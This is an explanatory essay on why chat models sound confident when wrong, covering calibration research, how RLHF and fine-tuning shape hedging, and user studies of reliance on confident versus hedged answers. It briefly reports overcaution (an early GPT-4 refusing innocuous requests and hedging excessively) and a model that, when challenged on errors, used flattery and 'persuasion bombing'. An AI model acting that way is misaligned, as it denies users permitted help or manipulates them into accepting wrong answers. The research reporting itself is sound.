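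To be useful, a warning must also distinguish the answers more likely to be wrong from the rest. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model which hedges uniformly "provides no signal". Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and attaches "I'm 60% sure" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reader still can't tell which answers to doubt. OpenAI's launch warning that ChatGPT sometimes gave incorrect answers was true but had the same limitation, because it applied equally to every reply.

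Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Yona, Geva and Matias found that published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

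With values that low, a model cannot avoid most of its errors by declining to answer without also withholding many correct answers. In the researchers' simulation, a model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. The researchers conclude that a model should give its doubtful answers with a hedge, so that readers still get the correct ones and are warned about the rest. This works only if the hedges match the model's internal confidence in each answer. Hedging cannot help with errors the model makes with high internal confidence, which the paper calls "honest mistakes".

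### What selective hedges save

An invented example shows how much such hedges could be worth. A reader has 100 answers. Sixty have a 5% chance of being wrong and 40 have a 50% chance, so the reader can expect 3 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. Checking an answer costs $1 and always reveals any error. Each undetected error costs $5.

| What the reader does | Answers checked | Expected undetected errors | Expected cost |
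|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every answer | 0 | 23 | 115 |
| Checks every answer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks 40 answers hedged at random | 40 | 13.8 | 109 |
| Checks 40 honestly hedged answers | 40 | 3 | 55 |

Here "honestly hedged" means that the model hedges all 40 of the doubtful answers and none of the others. If it hedges nothing or everything, the reader knows at most that 23% of the answers are wrong. Trusting an answer then loses the reader 0.23 × 5 = 1.15 on average, slightly more than checking it does, so the reader should check all 100. Honest hedges reduce the total loss by 45 compared with hedging nothing or everything, although they don't make any answer more accurate. Random hedges are worse than none if the reader relies on them.

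The hedges in this example have an AUROC of about 0.80, within the range that Yona, Geva and Matias found for numerical confidence scores, so the model doesn't need to be unusually good at detecting its own errors. It does need to hedge often enough. If it hedged only 20 of the 40 doubtful answers, a reader who checked only those 20 would miss 13 errors, and the total loss would rise from 55 to 85. The model in the earlier example of 100 questions would do worse, because 40% of its unhedged answers were wrong. Trusting one would bring an average loss of 2, twice the loss from a check, so the reader would do better to check every answer, and the hedges wouldn't reduce the checking.

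The saving also depends on the stakes. With 40 honestly hedged answers, the reader should trust everything if missing an error is less bad than making 2 checks, and check everything if it is worse than making 20. The hedges help only between those limits. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an abbreviation with a false figure for an elevator's capacity. Many readers could reasonably accept the meaning without checking, but anyone loading the elevator should look up its limit even if the answer is not hedged.

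## How chat training shaped the wording of doubt

An OpenAI help page warns users that ChatGPT "may express high confidence even in incorrect answers". In 2023 the models conveyed that confidence mostly by not mentioning doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic on 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any phrase about certainty. The rest were plain statements such as "The answer is (A)".

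The researchers also tried 48 longer prompts. When they asked for expressions of certainty or doubt, 65% of the answers included one, compared with 16% when they asked only for step-by-step reasoning. Across all 48 prompts, 20% of the answers had an emphatic phrase such as "I'm 100% certain" and 14% had a hedge. The emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, while guessing would have scored 25%. The phrases therefore carried some information about correctness, but almost half of the emphatic answers were wrong.

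### Flat statements in the training text

The text that base models imitate is probably part of the explanation. Encyclopedias, news reports and textbooks mostly state facts without hedges, and a writer who doesn't know someone's date of birth usually looks it up or leaves it out. In such text, a date almost always follows the words "was born on", so a base model with no information about the person will still give most of its probability to dates. It may spread that probability thinly over the whole year, but it samples only one day, and the resulting sentence looks just like one about a birthday that appears thousands of times in the training text.

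This account is an inference from how base models work, and it is hard to separate from the effects of later training. Zhou and colleagues point out that training text often comes only from the written internet, and they recommend adding podcasts, news transcripts and conversations so that models learn a wider range of hedges.

### OpenAI's three reasons

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described chat training in three steps. Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model so that it produced replies with higher scores. The whole method is called reinforcement learning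 from human feedback, or RLHF.

OpenAI gave three reasons why this process made false answers hard to fix. One was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The scores came from trainers' preferences, so a false reply that a trainer found convincing could score well.

Training ChatGPT to be more cautious also caused it to decline questions it could answer correctly. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that the models had real capabilities but that "it's hard to know what's useful and what's not." ChatGPT's refusals were an unreliable guide to what it could answer. OpenAI said it might claim not to know the answer to one phrasing of a question, then answer a slightly different phrasing correctly.

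The remaining reason was that trainers wrote the answers in the sample conversations from their own knowledge, although the best answer for the model to learn depends on the information the model already has.

OpenAI also reported that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and it blamed this preference for ChatGPT's wordiness. The preference could plausibly have affected accuracy too, because a longer answer has room for more claims.

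### How a correct example can teach invention

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman explained the problem with sample conversations in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley that The Decoder summarized. He compared a base model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, mostly teaches the model how to use that graph.

Suppose one training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the base model already has that fact in its graph, it learns to output what is in the graph. Another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If that fact is missing from the graph, the model can't learn to retrieve it, so the correct answer trains the model to make up a film title when it has no information about which one is right.

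The same reasoning applies when the example answer is "I don't know":

| Fact in the base model? | Answer in the training example | Behavior that the example teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The correct fact | Stating a stored fact |
| No | The correct fact | Inventing an answer of the right kind |
| No | "I don't know" | Declining when the fact is missing |
| Yes | "I don't know" | Withholding a stored fact |

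Trainers usually can't tell whether the base model has a fact, so they don't know which behavior they are teaching. Schulman saw the same problem when another model writes the examples. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, would hallucinate more because they would learn to answer like a model with a larger store of facts.

Schulman proposed a remedy that combines examples with reinforcement learning. Examples can teach the model phrases that express uncertainty, admit an error or question a false premise. When to use those phrases depends on which facts the model has learned, so examples can't teach that. Reinforcement learning might, because it scores the model's own answers.

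But the scoring that OpenAI used at the time was poorly suited to this. Its reward model learned which of two replies people preferred, with no effective signal of how much better that reply was. A rater's choice looks the same in the data whether the rejected reply was clumsy or dangerously false. Raters also lacked some of the information they needed to check claims, so their approval partly measured "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers usually mix correct and incorrect statements, sometimes with a single error in 100 lines of code, so one overall score is even less informative for them.

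### Testing the explanation

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that when a model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still do better in training by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It would then give the same kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

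To check this, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions. The right answers were split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar questions, and among all four letters for familiar ones. When tested on new questions, the model favored the correct letter if the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved toward 50% B and 50% C.

A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. Kang and colleagues judged how familiar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three versions:

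| Training answers | Behavior on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned at random | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar questions |

The last two models were trained on equally many examples of "I don't know", but only the one whose examples matched gaps in its knowledge learned to decline at the right times. This supports Schulman's view that examples must fit the particular model's knowledge.

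Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward for answering is:

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

In one version, the model also lost 3 points for declining, so answering was worthwhile if it had any chance of being right. In the other, it lost nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if that chance was above 60%. A blind guess among four options averages −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed, while the second increasingly declined. In both experiments the model could only guess or decline, so neither shows whether the same training would teach it to say "I think" in the right places.

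Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate about facts it already knows. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned fine-tuning examples with new facts more slowly than examples that matched their existing knowledge. As the models learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this result and looked for the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. They tested it on other questions that it had answered consistently before. Its accuracy on those reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy held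 steady.

Kaplan and colleagues found that how much a model forgot in fine-tuning depended heavily on the kind of new fact it was taught. After they taught the model that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the invented names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The kind of fact should have made little difference if fine-tuning simply taught the model to answer whether or not it knew. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

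This finding limits Schulman's explanation without refuting it. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" only for wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, whereas Schulman, like Kang and colleagues, was mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer. Fine-tuning can encourage a model to invent facts it lacks, and it can also damage the knowledge the model already has.

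Kaplan and colleagues also tried two ways to limit the damage. In the first, they trained only the model's attention layers, the parts that move information between words, and left the rest unchanged. In the second, called self-distillation, they kept a copy of the model from early in training and penalized the model whenever its probabilities moved away from the copy's. They tested both on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the dataset behind the recipe that had worried Schulman:

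| Training method | Fall in accuracy on known facts, from the peak | Replies preferred in a test of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

Training only the attention layers made the model somewhat less helpful, and in the earlier experiment the model trained this way learned almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation reduced helpfulness and learning only a little. Both methods reduce a source of wrong answers, but Kaplan and colleagues did not measure whether they change the wording of the remaining wrong answers.

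### Confidence inside the model

Schulman's remedy requires a model to have some internal signal of what it knows. A few months before ChatGPT's release, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues looked for one in Anthropic's models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They worked mostly with base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers.

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True), to measure its confidence.

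The method worked better when the model first saw several of its own attempts. In one example, it had to judge whether "James Monroe" was the third president of the United States after seeing other attempts that included "Thomas Jefferson" twice, "John Adams" and "George Washington". Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before they proposed any answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". To create training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question and counted how many were right. They then trained the largest model on trivia alone and used AUROC to measure how well P(IK) separated the questions it could answer from the rest:

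| Test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.93 |
| Trivia | 0.86 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 |

P(IK) was a strong signal on trivia and arithmetic but not far above the chance level of 0.5 on stories and word problems. Outside trivia, its percentages were often badly calibrated, even where it separated the questions well.

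The models also had trouble rejecting every answer on offer. When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Showing it 20 worked examples did not help. These were base models, so chat training can't have caused all of this problem.

None of these measures appears in an ordinary reply. P(IK) came from a component the team added to the network. They also considered having the model state its confidence as a percentage, but set that approach aside because early experiments showed no major gains.

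OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report compares the model's calibration before and after chat training on the same subset of MMLU questions. It groups answer options by the probability the model gave them and shows how often the options in each group were right. Before chat training, the probabilities generally matched the results, but afterward the match was significantly worse. Yet the same training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, the test with tempting wrong answers, where the base model had been only slightly better than GPT-3.5.

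A small experiment by Kadavath and colleagues suggests that some of this damage is reversible. Their own chat-trained models also looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment to a setting called temperature largely fixed the problem on three tests. Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities less extreme. With two options, the adjusted odds are:

new odds = (old odds)^(1 ÷ temperature)

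The researchers used a temperature of 2.5, which lowers a 95% probability (odds of 19 to 1) to about 76% (3.2 to 1), and a 99% probability to 86%. The adjustment doesn't change which answer the model considers most likely, so it works only if chat training has exaggerated the model's confidence but left it higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. Kadavath and colleagues caution that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

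These results describe probabilities rather than wording, so they can't by themselves explain the lack of hedges.

### How raters scored doubt

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues compared three related OpenAI models at different stages of training: a base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one trained with RLHF. They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions. When prompts asked for expressions of certainty, the base model and the fine-tuned one used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF models did the opposite. The training text may favor plain statements, but it apparently doesn't favor "I'm certain" over "I'm not sure".

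The team then examined four public preference datasets that developers had used to train an open-source reward model. Each item pairs a reply that a rater chose with one that the rater rejected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen replies and 5.02% of the rejected ones, while emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of the chosen replies and 2.95% of the rejected ones. The raters therefore slightly favored plain statements over emphatic ones and favored hedged replies least.

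The difference in hedging is statistically significant but small, and its cause is uncertain. The counts don't account for whether the texts were correct. If writers and models hedge more when they are wrong, raters may have rejected some hedged texts for their errors rather than their tone.

The reward model had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by a typical reply opening. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I think it's", −1.86. Correctness can't explain these scores if the openings named no city, but scores for openings may not carry over to complete answers.

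Reinforcement learning can turn even a slight preference into a nearly universal style. Suppose that raters choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 52 times out of 100. In the usual formula for reward models, the plain version's score would be higher by ln(52 ÷ 48), or 0.08. Developers commonly train the chat model to raise its score while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is:

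odds of plain wording after training = odds before training × e^(0.08 ÷ β)

A model that began by hedging half its answers would hedge 31% of them if β were 0.1, and only 2% if β were 0.02. The raters are almost indifferent in both cases, but the model gains a little reward each time it drops a hedge, and when β is small the penalty does little to stop it. Real training is messier, but Kadavath and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning as collapsing a model's predictions toward whatever earns the most reward.

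### Chat models that hedged too much

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models could become too cautious after RLHF, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging". An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes and added a warning about smoking. The released version gave a similar warning but then listed places to buy them. OpenAI attributed some undesired behavior to vague instructions for the people who rated replies. To correct it, the company used GPT-4 to classify replies according to written rules, and rewarded the model for answering harmless requests.

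Most of this caution concerned safety, and a cautious model can still be overconfident about facts. It can warn a user about smoking and, in the next sentence, invent the year a cigarette brand was founded. OpenAI also admitted at launch that ChatGPT too often repeated that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, another blanket warning.

The nine models Zhou and colleagues tested also varied. Claude 2 used hedges and emphatic phrases more evenly than the GPT models did, and two smaller chat models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges. The bias toward emphasis was therefore common among chat models in 2023, but chat training did not make it inevitable. It probably depended a good deal on what developers asked raters to reward.

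### Matching words to confidence

Linguistic calibration is the match between a model's accuracy and the certainty of its wording. Zhou and colleagues take the term from Mielke and colleagues. In an early attempt at linguistic calibration, Lin and colleagues trained language models to express their confidence about arithmetic in words, as Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022. Arithmetic is a convenient place to start because a program can check every answer, which is much harder for biographies or legal research.

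The easiest approach is to ask for hedges in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues showed that this makes phrases about certainty far more common, but that the models then use too many emphatic ones. Asking for hedges therefore gives users more information about the model's confidence, but also a new kind of misleading answer.

Changing the training examples goes further. In the "I don't know" experiment by Kang and colleagues, the trained model declined mainly the questions that the base model had failed to answer correctly. But developers must first find out what the base model can answer, which took 12 sampled answers per question in that experiment. The resulting labels may be wrong for another model that can answer different questions. Training a model this way also removes any correct guesses it would have made on unfamiliar questions.

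Long answers need a different method because a single reply contains many claims. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores replies for factual accuracy. Like the chat model, the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar material, and when its scores are too high, it rewards the chat model for inventing things. They found that scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low, so they built "conservative" reward models, which avoid overrating replies about unfamiliar subjects. In tests on biographies and on plots of books and films, this produced factual text more reliably than either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with a standard reward model. The chat model will probably also leave out some true but obscure details, because a conservative reward model will score some of those too low.

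Zhou and colleagues would rather change what raters reward. They suggest adding more hedged examples to preference data and training raters to notice their own bias against doubt. Developers could also swap the labels on some existing pairs so that the hedged text wins, but Zhou and colleagues warn that this might introduce new, unidentified biases. They also want the threshold for hedging to depend on the use, with more tolerance for unsupported certainty in entertainment than in critical work. They think a model should hedge without being asked and answer plainly only when its confidence is high. A plain statement would then indicate high confidence, whereas in 2023 it was the default wording for right and wrong answers alike.

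## What users do with confident and hedged answers

Several teams have tested how readers take a chat model's plain statements, and whether hedges would help them more.

The tests measure trust, reliance or both. Trust is an attitude, such as thinking that a system is competent or wanting to use it again. Reliance is what a person does with an answer, such as repeating it or acting on it. Reliance is justified if the answer is right, or likely enough to be right for the purpose. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. A hedge that lowers trust can still help users if it mostly stops them from accepting wrong answers.

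### Relying on the first few words

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people in the United States to imagine playing a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. On each of 106 turns, participants saw a question, usually about the capital of an obscure country, and the first words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer itself. They then chose either to rely on Marvin's unseen answer or to look the answer up later. The researchers picked the capitals that players of an online quiz found hardest to name, so participants had little except the wording to go on.

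| Opening words | Participants who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Each participant accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little. The published list has "I am not confident, maybe it's" twice, at 0% and 8%, a difference of two people.

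On average, participants relied on 89% of emphatic openings, 86% of plain ones and 10% of hedged ones. They treated an answer without a hedge almost the same as one that claimed certainty. For phrases in between, 52% of participants relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% relied on "I'm pretty certain it's". Sadi and colleagues count answers with "likely" as unhedged, which roughly matches how these participants treated them, although a third of participants would have looked up an answer that began "It is likely".

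Readers of other languages respond somewhat differently. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave the same choice to bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. In English, they relied on emphatic openings 66% of the time, well below the 89% in the earlier test, so the rate depends a good deal on who takes part and which phrases they see.

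Hedges are more common in Japanese than in English, and models reproduce the difference. When prompts asked GPT-4o to include a marker of certainty, 59% of the markers it used in Japanese were hedges, while almost all of those in English were moderate or emphatic. But the bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, perhaps because people are less likely to treat a phrase as a warning when they see it often.

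Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk from emphatic answers by multiplying the share that are wrong by the share that people rely on. For GPT-4o this gives:

| Language | Emphatic answers that were wrong | Emphatic answers relied on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

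For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the product was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that readers accept wrong emphatic answers as readily as right ones, which is plausible for obscure capitals but less so for subjects they know. It also leaves out hedged answers, so it doesn't count the extra reliance on them in Japanese.

### Learning when to believe Marvin

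Zhou and colleagues also ran three games in which participants saw Marvin's whole answer. Each game had 25 new participants and 50 rounds, and after every round they learned whether they had chosen well. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look up the answer. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so anyone who always relied on them would end with zero points.

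In the calibrated game, right answers were always emphatic and wrong ones were always hedged. The other two games had five exceptions to this pattern in the first 20 rounds and none in the last 30.

| Game | Exceptions in the first 20 rounds | Good choices, first 20 rounds | Good choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Five wrong answers were emphatic | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | Five right answers were hedged | 66% | 98% |

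In the calibrated game, participants chose well 97% of the time overall. People can evidently use hedges very effectively once they find them reliable.

One of the wrong emphatic answers in the overconfident game was "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville". (The capital is Port Vila.) Participants relied on 73% of these wrong answers, which was over-reliance judged by the outcome. Given what they could see, though, they were making a sensible bet. About two in three emphatic answers in those rounds were right, so relying on one earned a third of a point on average, while looking up the answer earned nothing.

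The five errors continued to affect participants' choices after they stopped. Participants in the overconfident game still made poor choices in 14% of the last 30 rounds, even though the wording had become a perfect guide to which answers were right. They relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% for the comparison group, which can explain only part of the shortfall. Most of the remaining mistakes were probably rejections of right answers. Participants in the underconfident game recovered completely.

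### Trust, agreement and correctness

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a setting closer to ordinary web search. The researchers had 404 people in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

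One group saw the answers without hedges. Another saw half of them with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third saw half of them with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers picked the answers to hedge at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
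|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Confidence in its answers (1 to 5) | | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Final answer agrees with the system's | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Final answer is correct | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |

Neither kind of hedge significantly changed how trustworthy people thought the system was. First-person hedges made people less keen to use it, less confident in its answers and less likely to agree with it. They also raised the accuracy of people's own answers by about 9 percentage points. With impersonal hedges, agreement was also lower and accuracy higher, but those differences were too small to rule out chance.

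The people without the system did best and were also faster. Of these, 93% said they had searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. Having the system raised accuracy from 78% to 89% when it was right, but lowered accuracy from 65% to 33% when it was wrong. A system that is wrong half the time will do more harm than good, so this result shouldn't count against more accurate systems.

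"I'm not sure" worked better than "It's not clear", apparently because first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, including the answers it didn't hedge. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues looked at questions where the system gave a wrong, unhedged answer. The group with first-person hedges got 44% of these questions right, while the groups with impersonal hedges and with no hedges each got 33%.

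The participants' explanations fit this reading. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Doubt about the system, unlike doubt about one question, is a reason to check all its answers. That wariness was useful here because the system was so often wrong.

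### What people can tell from an explanation

Chat models usually give reasons with their answers, and readers might try to judge the answers by those reasons. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which the participants couldn't see.

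In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the explanations that the models gave by default. AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, was much lower for the people than for the models:

| Model and questions | Internal confidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

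The models' confidence was a fair guide to which answers were doubtful, but little of that information reached the reader. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure of, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people who expected ordinary performance would have guessed too high. The selection doesn't explain the low AUROC, because each set contained plenty of right and wrong answers to tell apart. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers about it.

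In the second experiment, the researchers varied the stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the reasons (long, short or none) in the explanations shown to the other 179 participants. Participants gave lower ratings to answers that expressed more doubt and higher ratings to those with longer explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were about 115 words, compared with 34 for the short ones. The extra text didn't help participants distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training on raters' preference for long replies may therefore have increased readers' confidence without changing accuracy.

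Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases from the second experiment in which "not sure" coincided with low internal confidence, "somewhat sure" with medium and "sure" with high. In those cases, participants' ratings were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better than readers of the default explanations. Because these cases were selected from existing data, participants had no chance to learn that the hedges were reliable. The Marvin games suggest that they would have done even better if they had.

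But better judgments about the model did not lead to better answers. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the model's hedges to its internal confidence did not change participants' accuracy, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a better one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search the web for one, and their accuracy improved. Much of a hedge's value therefore depends on whether the reader can check the answer, and how easily.

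The second experiment also showed that prompting a model to express doubt can lead it to give a false reason for that doubt. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### The costs of hedging

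Hedges can put people off correct answers. In the underconfident Marvin game, five hedged right answers were enough to bring good choices down to 66% in the early rounds. Kim and colleagues found a smaller cost. The figures below are the shares of participants' final answers that were correct:

| | System right, no hedge | System right, hedge | System wrong, no hedge | System wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
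| First-person hedges | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal hedges | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. If that share is *q*, a hedge placed at random raises accuracy when:

(1 − *q*) × gain on wrong answers > *q* × loss on right answers

With the unrounded figures, the gain from a first-person hedge was 8.4 points and the loss was 3.0, so random hedges would help on average as long as the system was right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 and the loss was 11.7, which puts the limit at about 57%. These limits are rough because they rest on an exploratory analysis of eight questions, and readers would probably respond differently to a system they knew to be reliable. They do suggest that hedging that helps users of an inaccurate system could harm users of an accurate one. A model that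 is right 95% of the time has to hedge selectively, because most hedges placed at random would fall on correct answers.

Participants also spent more time on a question when the answer had an impersonal hedge, about 2.2 minutes compared with 1.8 when it had no hedge.

Users may prefer an assistant that sounds sure, which gives developers another reason to avoid hedges. First-person hedges lowered participants' wish to use the system by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and one participant complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers". The raters whose choices were used to train earlier chat models also had a slight bias against hedged text. Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, told Axios that developers optimize for things like speed and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth.

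The evidence for this preference is weaker than it may seem. The fictional search engine hedged half its answers, many of them correct, and users might mind hedges less if they were rarer and more often attached to wrong answers. Impersonal hedges did not reduce users' wish to use the system, but they also improved accuracy less. A company that tested only for user satisfaction might well choose impersonal hedges or none, and not notice the lost accuracy.

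### From artificial tasks to work

All of these experiments used artificial tasks. The Marvin participants judged capitals they had no need to know, and in the opening-words test they never saw an answer. Steyvers and colleagues asked for a probability, which few users would work out for themselves. Kim and colleagues used realistic questions, but they point out that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own, or when they use a system repeatedly.

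The participants were probably more attentive than ordinary users. Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of the players in their games to remove people who weren't trying, and Kim and colleagues discarded 38% of completed responses under quality rules set in advance. Even these participants checked less than they reported. In the three groups with AI answers, people said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the link titles.

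Evidence from workplaces is less direct. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a Harvard study found that when professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output, it responded with "persuasion bombing". The more they pushed back on answers they believed were wrong, the more persuasion techniques it used, including flattery. The finding describes the model's behavior, not how often the consultants gave way. It suggests that asking the model again is a poor way to check an answer, as the lawyer Steven Schwartz found when ChatGPT assured him that an invented case was real. A chatbot can also back down when challenged, and Axios notes that many users will be familiar with one admitting an error and then making another.

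At work, the wording of an answer may matter less than whether anyone cares about mistakes, because a hedge can hardly help if no one reads closely enough to notice it. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Other field evidence is limited to individual failures. Axios reports that a journalist who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotes that an AI tool had invented, and that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes in a book about AI and truth. Along with *Mata v. Avianca*, these cases show that professionals whose work depends on accuracy can miss false AI output. They can't show whether a hedge would have made those professionals check, because there is no comparison with similar people who saw one. A developer could measure that by varying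 the hedges at random among its real users and recording which answers they verified.

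## Why models guess at facts they have not learned

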